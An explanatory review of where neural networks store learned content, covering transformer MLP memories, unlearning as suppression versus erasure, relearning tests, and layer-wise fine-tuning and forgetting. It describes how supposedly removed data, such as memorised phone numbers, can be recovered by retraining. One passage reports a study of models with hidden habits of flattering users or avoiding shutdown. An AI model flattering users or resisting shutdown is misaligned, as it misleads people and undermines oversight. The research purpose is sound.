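# Where neural networks store learned content, and whether the place decides how removable or durable it is

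## What it means for content to be stored somewhere and to last

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations, arranged in layers, whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network makes a prediction on an example, and an algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). After training, a model can name capital cities, write code and recite software licences. Everything it has learned is in the weights, and nobody typed any of it into a database.

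People often have practical reasons for wanting to know where in a network's weights a particular fact or skill is stored. A company that must remove someone's private data from a model wants to know which weights to change. A developer who has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests wants to know whether the next round of training will undo that. It would help both if the place where content is stored predicted how easily it can be removed or whether it will survive further training. Researchers disagree on whether it does, partly because they mean different things by "place" and by "removed".

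### Inside a transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that all have the same design. For each token, the model carries a vector, a long list of numbers, from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

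Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "she" can pick up something from a name ten words earlier. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

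Layers only add to the vector, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information stays there unless a later layer deletes it, for instance by adding its negative. A late layer can therefore cancel what an early layer contributed without changing the early layer's weights.

The MLP holds many of the weights and gets most of the attention in research on facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating it as a memory with keys and values. It has two weight matrices. Each row k_i of the first is a key, and the matching row v_i of the second is a value vector. The layer multiplies the incoming vector x with every key, passes the products through a simple non-linear function f, and uses the results as the amounts in which it mixes the value vectors:

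MLP(x) = Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = f(x · k_i)

If the text so far matches a key, the activation m_i is large and v_i goes into the sum. Otherwise, m_i is at or near zero and v_i contributes almost nothing.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys match in a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer and gave graduate students the 25 text openings that activated each key most. The students found a recognisable pattern for every key. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Surface patterns, such as a shared last word, dominated layers 1 to 9, and topics became more common from layer 10 on.

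In the same experiments, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top predicted word differed from the top word of every value vector in it. This is evidence against each row storing one fact. A fact may well be a sum over hundreds of rows, none of which contains it. Many newer models use a gated MLP with a third matrix, as Zhang and colleagues note, so the formula is a simplification for them, but much of the research on where facts are stored still relies on it.

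### Depth, function and exact weights

"Where is this fact stored?" can be a question about depth, meaning which layer holds the fact, counting from the input. Layers near the input are called early (some papers say lower or shallow), and layers near the output are called late (or higher or deep). Depth is the easiest kind of place to experiment with, because a researcher can train some layers and leave the others unchanged.

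Where content is stored can also be a question about function. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, studied how models with seven to nine billion weights recall which sport an athlete plays. Some MLP layers look the fact up, adding information about the sport to the running vector as the model processes the athlete's name. Other components read it out, turning that information into the next word of the answer. To find the lookup layers, the team trained probes, small classifiers that predict the sport from the vector at a given layer, and picked the layers where the probes' accuracy climbs steeply. The difference matters to them because an edit to the readout alone leaves the information in the vector, where a differently worded question may still retrieve it. They suspect that methods which trace only a component's effect on the output, such as causal tracing, tend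 to pick out the readout components. Lookup has to come before readout, so function and depth are related, but one layer could look up one fact and read out another.

Finally, place can mean a particular set of weights, wherever in the network they are. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, use a random 10% of all the value vectors in a model. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, select individual weights, assigning each group of facts a random 5% of them, spread over nearly all the layers. Such a set has no particular depth or obvious function. Both teams choose the set before the model sees the facts, then use gradient masking, which lets chosen training examples update only chosen weights. The alternative is to train normally and then use a localization method to find the facts. Boglioni and colleagues object that this is circular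 because, without an independent record of where the facts are, the method can only be checked against itself or another method.

### Suppression and erasure

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on new data, usually far less data than the original training (pretraining) used. Freezing means keeping some weights fixed while the rest continue to change. Unlearning changes a trained model so that chosen content goes and everything else stays, and in practice it is often fine-tuning with an unusual objective. Whoever does it draws up a forget set, with the content to remove, and a retain set, with material on which the model should perform as before. One common method, gradient difference, minimises

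Loss = −Loss_forget + α · Loss_retain

Because of the minus sign, training worsens the model's performance on the forget set, while the second term, weighted by α, preserves its performance on the retain set.

This objective refers only to the model's outputs, not to what remains in the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal methods, which target the influence of training data on a model's parameters, from suppression methods, which target its outputs, and warns that treating the two as interchangeable misleads people about what unlearning can do for legal compliance. *Position* (2026) is stricter and would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to produce the model that training without the forget data would have given. This would exclude trained refusals, overwritten answers and output filters. The field uses the word more loosely,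 so the useful distinction is between suppression, where the content no longer appears in answers but someone could recover it from the weights, and erasure, where nothing is left to recover.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give erasure an exact definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, say whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Then U has erased the answer if and only if

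I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity helps in predicting another. Had the other year been the true one, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

A network can stop reporting a feature while still storing information about it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a very small network to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them. They then trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, while keeping the compressing half frozen. Afterwards, B's output scored 0.505 at telling whether B was present, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, the bias that sets the output's threshold, raised the score to 0.815.

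### Four outcomes and a phone number

Suppose a model has memorised the phone numbers of a hundred people from a leaked directory, one of whom we'll call Marta Lindqvist. The developer wants to remove all hundred numbers, and fine-tunes the last few layers until the model gives a wrong number whenever someone asks for one of them. The developer could hope for four separate results.

1. The number stops appearing in answers, including answers to reworded questions.
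2. Other abilities survive. The model still knows the public library's number and writes as well as before.
3. The number stays away under unrelated fine-tuning, for example when a customer trains the model on recipes.
4. The number stays away when someone retrains part of the removed content. An attacker who has 80 of the hundred numbers fine-tunes the model on those and asks for the other 20, of which Marta's is one.

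The developer's method can pass on the first three counts and fail on the last. The early layers never changed, so they still add Marta's number to the running vector, and the late layers have learned to cancel numbers from the directory. Training the model on 80 of those numbers undoes the cancelling for Marta's too, because the late layers had cancelled all hundred numbers in the same way. The 80 numbers wouldn't help anyone guess hers, so if the model now gives it, it was in the weights all along.

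Deeb and Roger run the relearning test by splitting the forgotten facts at random, retraining on one part and measuring accuracy only on the rest. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, they tried three unlearning methods on facts from pretraining, tuned so that general performance hardly dropped. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. They also ran an experiment close to the phone directory. They froze the second half of a model's layers and taught it invented birthdays until it got 98% right. Then they froze the first half instead and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, against 82% on the ones to be kept. Retraining brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached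 at most 31.2% after the same kind of retraining, so models learned very little from the test itself.

Failing this test is strong evidence of suppression, but passing it is weaker evidence of removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, exposing 80 of them would not expose the other 20. Results also depend on how the model learned the facts. Two of the three unlearning methods held recovery below 35% for birthdays learned by ordinary fine-tuning, so experiments on freshly planted facts can make a method look better than it would on pretrained ones.

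Rupa and Andy (2026) show how different the third and fourth outcomes are. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, they suppressed one memorised secret in a small transformer. After fifty steps of fine-tuning on other text from the same domain, the secret's probability was still below 0.0026. Training on the secret itself raised it above 0.9 within one to three steps, depending on which weights they had edited. This test is harsher than the attack on the phone directory because it teaches the model the secret it is testing for. Deeb and Roger object to counting steps at all, because without a good baseline nobody can tell whether training quickly retaught the content or uncovered what was still there. But a sister model with nine memorised sequences provides other evidence that the content was still there. After Rupa and Andy edited its weights until recall fell by four orders of magnitude, a probe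 tested on sequences it had not trained on still distinguished memorised from control text every time.

The third outcome is not reliable either. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that in networks whose concepts are logical clauses, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could bring back an erased one. The weights moved back along the line on which the erasure had pushed them, rather than just drifting at random.

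### The intuitive hypothesis

Researchers commonly expect content in early layers to last and content in late layers to be easily lost. This expectation comes from transfer learning, the practice of reusing a trained network for a new task. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) repeats the usual advice that early layers should preserve the general features they learn, while later layers should adapt. Measurements also support the expectation. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found that fine-tuning this early transformer changed representations in the lower layers far less than those in the higher ones. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the sharpest change in the final layers of models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They describe those layers as the main site of catastrophic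 forgetting (the loss of old abilities during new training) and the middle layers as a stable substrate for memory.

Inferring the hypothesis from such measurements requires several assumptions. One is that the content has a particular depth, but a fact that is a sum over value vectors in a dozen layers is neither early nor late. Another is that the distance weights or representations move tracks the damage to the content they hold. Zhao and colleagues measured the movement and inferred the forgetting from it, but a small shift in an early layer passes through every layer above it, and a large shift in a late layer may leave a given fact intact.

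Content that survives in an early layer must still reach the model's output to appear in its answers. Marta's number survived, but anyone who asked the model for it would have concluded that it was gone. Content can therefore last in the weights without appearing in the answers. This is a problem for someone who wants to keep the content, because the model doesn't produce it, and for someone who wants to remove it, because it is still stored.

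The last assumption is that later training leaves the early layers mostly alone. Training recipes may do that, but an unlearning method can target any layer. Samanta and colleagues let the early, compressing half of their small network learn as fast as the rest while they suppressed B. B's contribution to the compressed representation shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias now gave a score of 0.501, although more flexible probes still found traces of B. Even training on the other 15 outputs alone, with no penalty on B, could weaken it. We can't estimate the size of the effect in a language model from a network with 16 inputs. But in this network, B had survived in the early half because the experimenters froze that half, and it mostly disappeared from there when they let that half train.

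## How fine-tuning changes early and late layers

Samanta and colleagues chose which half of their small network could change. In ordinary fine-tuning, all layers can change, and how much each one does depends on the gradient that reaches it and on how the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) uses that gradient. A short calculation shows how depth affects this.

### The update to a single layer

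Take a plain network first, without attention or residual connections. Layer l multiplies the incoming activations h_{l−1} by a weight matrix W_l and applies a simple function f to each number in the result:

z_l = W_l h_{l−1}, h_l = f(z_l)

Let L be the loss, the number that training reduces, and let δ_l be the error signal at layer l, meaning the rates at which L changes with each number in z_l. A weight in row i and column j affects the loss only by multiplying the j-th incoming activation, and the product goes only into the i-th number of z_l. The gradient for that weight is therefore the i-th error signal times the j-th activation. With learning rate η, plain gradient descent changes the whole matrix by

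ΔW_l = −η δ_l h_{l−1}ᵀ

At the output, δ comes straight from the prediction error. Every earlier layer gets its error signal from the layer after it:

δ_l = f′(z_l) ⊙ (W_{l+1}ᵀ δ_{l+1})

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. By the time the signal reaches layer 1, it has passed through the weights of all the later layers. This procedure is backpropagation.

The same rule applies to the value vectors in a transformer's MLP. For each token, the update to v_i is −η m_i δ, where m_i is the activation of its key and δ is the error signal at the MLP's output. If recipes never activate a key, fine-tuning on recipes doesn't change its value vector, whether it's in layer 2 or layer 30. Depth affects the update only through δ, while m_i depends on how much the new data overlaps with the inputs that activate the key.

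### Why early layers often move less

Each backward step multiplies the error signal by a weight matrix and by the slope of the activation function f. If every step leaves the signal at most 0.9 times as long, layer 1 of a 32-layer network receives at most 4% of the signal at layer 32, since 0.9³¹ is about 0.038. *LAARA* (2026), which proposes a way to divide a fine-tuning budget between layers, includes a lemma that gradient norms never grow on the way back to the input. In its argument, each step multiplies the norm by at most βγ, where β is the steepest slope of f and γ is the most that a weight matrix can stretch a vector, so the argument works only if βγ is at most 1.

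Transformers fit this picture badly, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If x_l = x_{l−1} + F_l(x_{l−1}), and g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to x_l, then

g_{l−1} = g_l + J_lᵀ g_l

where J_l is the matrix of F_l's derivatives. The first term is the later layer's error signal, passed back whole. The second can add to it or partly cancel it, but repeated multiplication no longer forces the signal towards zero.

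How gradients reach the early layers also depends heavily on layer normalisation, a rescaling step that these formulas leave out. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) proves that the direct path exists in Pre-LN models, which rescale before attention or the MLP, but not in Post-LN models, which rescale after the addition. It adds that the direct path alone does not bound the gradient's total size. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) derives that under Pre-LN, gradients reaching earlier layers can become arbitrarily large as activations grow. In measurements for *Peri-LN* (2025), gradients shrank towards the early layers at the end of Post-LN training and grew towards them at the start of Pre-LN training. BERT is a Post-LN model, so its lower layers may change little in fine-tuning partly because of a design that most newer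 language models have dropped.

The optimiser loosens the link further. Most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative, which changes each weight by

Δw = −η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant. If all of a weight's gradients are a hundred times smaller, m and √v both shrink a hundredfold and the step stays almost the same. Adam can therefore turn the tiny gradients of a nearly inactive value vector into steps of ordinary size, so a weak error signal isn't enough by itself to keep an early layer from changing. A weight moves far if its gradients keep the same sign and hardly moves if the sign keeps flipping. An early layer may stay put because its features already suit the new task, so the data gives its weights no steady direction.

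Developers also deliberately limit how much early layers change. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists freezing the early layers, unfreezing them gradually and giving each layer its own learning rate among the usual ways to preserve pretrained information. When a developer has used one of these methods, the early layers change little because the method limits their updates.

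Gradients do not vary with depth in the same way across current models. *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (2025) trained several models to work out why a writer had revised a text. In Mistral-7B, gradients varied strongly in almost all layers. In an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, they varied little in layers 0 to 5 (except 3), near the input, and in layers 21 to 25. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) found nearly the reverse of the textbook pattern. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's own matrices and trains a small added product, BA, beside each one. Before training, they ranked the entries of all the B matrices by gradient on maths problems, in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. Between 70% and 98% of the highest-ranked entries were in layers 0 to 4.

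### What the transfer-learning experiments measured

Early layers' reputation for generality comes from image networks. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, with about 645,000 images each. They trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of the A network, gave the layers above them random weights and trained the result on B, either freezing the copied layers or training them too. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from the B network.

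When the copied layers were frozen, the first two transferred from A to B almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly when layer 3 was included, and further with layers 4 to 7. Some of this loss came from features that were too specific to A, but the control points to a second cause. Its frozen layers came from a network already trained on B, and the layers above them were retrained on B. Accuracy still fell when the frozen layers ended at layers 3 to 6, and most of all at 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other while training together, and retraining only the upper layers did not restore that fit. This lost co-adaptation caused most of the drop at layers 3 to 5, and specificity caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. When the copied layers were trained too, the control returned to roughly normal accuracy.

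Networks with layers copied from a network trained on A, then fine-tuned on B, surprisingly did better on B than networks trained only on B. The improvement averaged 1.6%, or 2.1% when at least five layers came from A, and it lasted through 450,000 further training steps. Longer training doesn't explain it, because the control trained just as long without improving.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested how much a network's performance on the task it was trained for depends on what each layer has learned. They trained image classifiers, then reset one layer to the random values it had before training, leaving the others unchanged. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, resetting the first layer ruined the predictions, while resetting any other layer hardly mattered. They call layers critical if resetting them ruins the predictions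 and ambient if it hardly matters. VGG networks, which are deeper and convolutional, had more critical layers, also near the input.

ResNets are the closer comparison for a transformer because both have residual connections. Their critical layers were spread through the network's depth, but resetting most single blocks had little effect. In a 152-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, resetting one block raised the error from 8.54% to 8.74% on average, not counting the first block of each stage.

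Ambient layers still matter. When the team gave any layer of the digit network new random values, different from its starting ones, accuracy fell to chance because the other layers had trained around the original values. Resetting all the ambient layers to their starting values together also did damage that resetting them one at a time had not. About half of them could be reset together without this damage if they were grouped carefully, for example by taking every other layer.

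#### Training the head first

How much fine-tuning changes a lower layer can depend on the layer above it. To reuse an image network for new labels, people usually take off its output layer, or head, and attach one with random weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed this with two linear layers. The lower layer B turns an input x into features, and the head v turns those into the prediction v·Bx. For squared error and a correct answer y, the gradient for the lower layer is

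∇_B L = 2 (v·Bx − y) v xᵀ

This is the same product as before, with 2(v·Bx − y)v as the error signal. A random v typically makes the error large and sends it back in an arbitrary direction, so the lower layer starts adapting good features to a bad head. Because of the factor xᵀ, B changes only along input directions that occur in the new data. The head then learns to fit the changed features, so it does badly on unfamiliar inputs, whose features have changed less.

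Their remedy is to train the head alone until it fits, then train the whole network. They tested this on image datasets, with ten tests on unfamiliar data, such as real photographs after training on sketches. Average accuracy on those tests was 59.3% with full fine-tuning, 66.2% with only the head trained, and 68.9% with the head trained first and then everything. On data like the training data, the scores were 85.1%, 82.9% and 85.7%, respectively. In one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average, compared with 0.0011 when the head was trained first, although both methods allowed every layer to change.

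Leaving pretrained features alone helps only when they are good. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning scored 71% on unfamiliar animals, while head-only training scored 66%. This kind of transfer also uses a new head with random weights, which disrupts the early layers at the start of training. A language model that is still trained to predict text usually keeps its pretrained output layer, so its early layers avoid this disruption.

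#### The best layer to tune depends on the data

Lee and colleagues tried tuning early layers while freezing late ones, the reverse of the usual practice. They trained image networks on one dataset, then adapted them to a related one by tuning a single block of layers and freezing the rest. Tuning the first block worked best when the new images were blurred or otherwise corrupted. Tuning a middle block worked best when the classes stayed the same but contained different kinds of object, and tuning the last layer worked best when the labels had changed. On a version of CIFAR-10 with swapped labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on), tuning the best single block gave 93.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for tuning the whole network.

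Their two-layer theory explains why. Let the network be v·f(Bx). If a corruption turns each input x into Ax, and A is invertible, replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes it exactly. Changing only the head, v, may not undo it, because the old first layer can lose information about the corrupted input. If instead the correct outputs are all multiplied by t, replacing v with tv is enough. These results are about what each layer can express, so they hold for any amount of new data. But the advantage of tuning one block over tuning the whole network depends on the new data being limited. First-block tuning's lead shrank as the team gave the network more corrupted images.

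In a further experiment, they added noise to the weights of one block of a trained CIFAR-10 network, so that the location of the problem was known in advance. They then tuned one block and froze the rest. The table gives the accuracy afterwards, in per cent.

| Tuned part | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
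| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Everything | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Tuning the damaged part worked about as well as any other option, and usually much better than tuning a different part. The exception is the last column, where tuning the third block fully compensated for a damaged last layer. A successful repair therefore doesn't prove that the repaired weights were the damaged ones. Lee and colleagues also divided each layer's gradient norm by the norm of its weights. This ratio identified the noisy block wherever it was, so it depended more on the mismatch between network and data than on depth.

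In language models, the best layers to tune also depend on the task. *LinguaMap* (2026) trained models to answer consistently in the intended language, and the best results came from tuning only the last layer of Bloom-7.1B or the last two of Qwen-3-32B. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), which trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences between answers, tuning the early layers helped substantially, while tuning the late ones helped little.

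### Supervised fine-tuning of language models

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model on example prompts with good answers. Zhao and colleagues compared models from the open OLMo2 family and Mistral-7B before and after fine-tuning, and found the sharpest changes in the final layers. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same pattern. In the 32-billion-weight OLMo2, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight version, the weights moved by about 0.05 in the early layers and by more than 0.10 in the last.

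Other studies have also found larger changes in later layers. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on three kinds of task and found that representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports the largest divergence at the third-to-last layer of its model, but describes the evidence as correlational. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a transformer trained on orbits changed weights by less than 2% of their size in blocks 0 to 4 and by more than 10% in blocks 5 to 10.

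The pattern is common, but representations are a poor guide to which weights produced it, since a change made at layer 3 also changes the representations at layer 56. In Sehanobish and Lovering's LoRA experiments, most of the entries they chose to train were in the first five layers, but the model's predictions, read off layer by layer, changed most in the late layers.

Weight change is more direct evidence, though Zhao and colleagues measured it only in the attention matrices. *GradES* (2025) found consistently larger gradients in the MLP matrices when a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model was fine-tuned. This doesn't show how the MLP changes would be spread across layers, but it suggests that Zhao and colleagues left out a large part of the change, and the part most relevant to research on facts. They suggest that the late layers change most because the training signal weakens as it travels back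 through the network, but residual connections and Adam make that doubtful as a full explanation.

Their interventions address more directly what fine-tuning damages. In one, they replaced blocks of layers in the 13-billion-weight base model with the fine-tuned versions and tested it on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Replacing the first or last fifth lowered accuracy by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. In another, they divided the layers into five segments and trained LoRA matrices in some of them, and the choice of segments substantially affected how well the models learned. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, training one middle segment brought the 7-billion-weight model to 37.5%, against 28% for LoRA in all layers. Training only early or late segments generally gave worse results than training all layers.

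The models differ much less in what they lost. The team measured perplexity on the texts of two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and MT-Bench. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model assigns to each actual token, so lower is better.

| Layers tuned (OLMo2-13B) | Perplexity on IFEval | Perplexity on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.53 | 13.58 |
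| Middle segments | 14.54 | 13.60 |
| First segment | 14.61 | 13.63 |
| Last segment | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| All layers | 14.70 | 13.76 |

Zhao and colleagues read the table as evidence that tuning the middle layers effectively mitigates catastrophic forgetting. On IFEval, the perplexity gap between the middle and last segments is 0.11, or less than 1%. The typical token's probability went from 6.88% to 6.83%, and to 6.80% with all layers tuned. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, so we can't tell whether another random seed would produce the same order. If the order is real, it doesn't favour early layers. Tuning the first segment raised perplexity by 0.08, two thirds of the rise from tuning the last, even though early layers barely change when all layers are trained.

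Perplexity on prompts like these is also an insensitive measure of memory, because a model could forget a few hundred phone numbers without any visible change in perplexity.

### Does transferable mean durable?

Early features can transfer to a new task without lasting through further training, though people often infer the second from the first. Yosinski and colleagues measured transfer with the copied layers frozen, so the features could not change. The result shows that task B can use features from task A. When the team let the copied layers learn, they measured accuracy on B. The lasting gain is good evidence that training on A left something useful behind after 450,000 steps, but it doesn't show that the networks could still do A. They had lost the upper layers trained on A before training on B began.

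Features that many tasks use may be more exposed to change. Under the update rule, a weight can change only when the new data activates its input. Shared features are active on many kinds of data, whereas most fine-tuning won't change a value vector that responds to one athlete's name. If a shared feature already suits the new task, its gradients may cancel and leave it unchanged, but if the new task needs a slightly different version, fine-tuning will change the feature for the old task too.

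Li and colleagues found evidence for this second case. For each task, they estimated which attention heads, MLPs and other components the output depended on, then compared pairs of unlike tasks, such as sentiment classification and translation. The more important components two tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one tended to hurt performance on the other. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the lost performance, so the overlap caused at least part of the loss. The models were small by current standards, with at most 7 billion weights. Still, the results count against simply assuming that reusable components are safe to train further.

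### Does a small weight change mean unchanged behaviour?

For small updates, the change in a model's output f is roughly

Δf ≈ Σ_l ⟨∂f/∂W_l, ΔW_l⟩

where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Each layer contributes its weight change times the output's sensitivity to that change. A plot of distance moved shows only the first factor. The bias in Samanta and colleagues' network, a single number that brought back much of a suppressed feature, is a small case of high sensitivity.

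Sehanobish and Lovering show that weight changes of similar size can have very different effects on a language model's output. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores a model's sampled answers against each other. Before this training, the model got 9.5% of the problems right. Training 10,000 randomly chosen LoRA entries raised this to 9.8%, while training 10,000 chosen by gradient raised it to 64.2%, slightly above the 62.8% from training all the entries. In a related comparison on other maths problems, randomly chosen entries moved about as far overall as the selected ones, but training them hardly changed the model's predicted tokens.

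Under supervised fine-tuning, the choice of entries made little difference. The same model averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks with 50,000 random entries, 61.9% with entries selected by average gradient, and 62.4% with full LoRA, up from 53.0% before training. The researchers attribute the contrast to how similar successive gradients are. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, successive gradients in the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 0.76 under supervised fine-tuning and 0.04 under GRPO. When gradients point in similar directions, the model can learn the task by updating almost any subset of its weights.

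Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how much a layer changed and how important it was. The layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the ones the task depended on. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found much the same in their digit networks, where the amount a layer changed during training did not obviously predict how much resetting it would hurt performance. Large internal changes can also have little visible effect. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) followed three pretrained models whose representations reorganised substantially during fine-tuning while their refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed near 2 to 3%. A finer measure did show shifts in their output probabilities, so whether behaviour counts as unchanged depends partly on the measure used.

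The effect of an update also depends on what the model has already learned. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared models that had a bad habit, such as flattering users or avoiding shutdown, only in narrow circumstances with controls that lacked the habit. The researchers trained 5% of each model's weights on 450 examples that openly showed the habit. For all five habits tested, the model that already had the habit in narrow form came to show it more broadly, and sooner, than its control.

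## Which layers cause forgetting when tasks are learned in sequence

The size of a layer's change is a poor guide to its effect, so a researcher who wants to find the layers that cause forgetting has to stop some layers from changing, or restore their old weights afterwards, and then test the old task again. Such experiments have traced forgetting to early, middle or late layers, depending on the network and the tasks.

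### The case for late layers

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, made the classic case that forgetting happens near the output. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet image classifiers on one task, then on a second, without showing them the first task's images again. In one pair of tasks, the network learned five of CIFAR-10's ten classes and then the other five. Each task had its own head, and the two shared all the other layers. The second pair used the same labels and a single head for both tasks, but changed the kinds of images under each label. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 superclasses, so a network could learn "trees" from maples and "aquatic mammals" from dolphins, then continue with willows and whales.

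They first used CKA to compare each layer's representations before and after the second task. Early representations stayed much the same and late ones changed considerably. As in the fine-tuning studies, this is weak evidence about which weights caused the forgetting. Next, they froze layers during the second task, starting from the input. Freezing the lowest few had little effect on how well the network learned the second task, so those layers didn't need to change. Changes to them might still have contributed to forgetting when they weren't frozen.

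In the most direct test, researchers reset blocks of layers after the second task to their values from the end of the first, leaving the other layers unchanged. On CIFAR-10, resetting the highest layers raised first-task accuracy significantly, while resetting the same number of lowest layers had much less effect. Two common remedies for forgetting, penalising changes to important weights and mixing old examples into the new training, worked mainly by keeping the representations in later layers stable.

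Part of the forgetting came from the new head. In all three architectures, the network forgot less when the team trained the second task's head alone for up to five epochs before training the whole network. Training in the same order protected pretrained features in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

Much of what the networks needed for the first task was still there after they had forgotten it. The team used first-task images to train a linear classifier on the internal activations of these networks. VGG's accuracy on the first task had fallen from 79.7% to 58.8%, but the linear classifier reached 79.0%. The corresponding figures were 77.1%, 59.2% and 75.9% for ResNet, and 86.9%, 47.5% and 80.2% for DenseNet. The same kind of classifier reached only 42% to 54% on untrained networks, so the number of activations alone doesn't explain the result. However, features learned on the second task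 alone might also have been good enough to learn the first task afresh. A network trained only on the second task would have been a better control.

### Why moderately similar tasks interfere most

Ramasesh and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model, in which only the last layer changes during the second task. The network's output is a weighted sum of features:

f(x) = Σ_μ θ_μ g_μ(x)

The features g_μ stay frozen after the first task, and training adjusts the weights θ_μ. Write L′(x′) for the rate at which the loss on a new example x′ changes with the network's output. A gradient step on the second task changes θ_μ by −η Σ g_μ(x′) L′(x′), summed over the new examples. Putting this into the formula for f gives the change in the output for an old image x:

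Δf(x) = −η Σ_{x′} Θ(x, x′) L′(x′), where Θ(x, x′) = Σ_μ g_μ(x) g_μ(x′)

Θ measures how far the old and new images activate the same features. It follows that

|Δf(x)| ≤ η ‖Θ(x)‖ ‖L′‖

where Θ(x) lists the overlaps of x with all the new examples, and L′ lists the loss rates on them. If the new images activate quite different features from the old ones, the first factor is close to zero and the old outputs hardly move. If the two tasks are nearly identical, the network already gets the new examples right, so the second factor is small, and further training helps the old task anyway. Tasks of intermediate similarity have enough overlap to disturb the old outputs and enough error to push them the wrong way.

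The bound gives the conditions under which forgetting must be small, but it doesn't guarantee that forgetting is large between them. To test whether it is, the team blended each image and its label from a dissimilar second task with an image and label from the first task, in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

Similarity here means how alike the network's representations of the tasks are, which depends on its earlier training. A network trained to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task also used objects than when it used animals. The result reversed for a network trained on two animals and two objects together, which forgot most about the classes most like the second task. The first network's training had not required it to represent animals and objects differently, so even an animal task overlapped with what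 it had learned. Adding a third category, "other", of pictures from the remaining classes taught the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and reduced forgetting.

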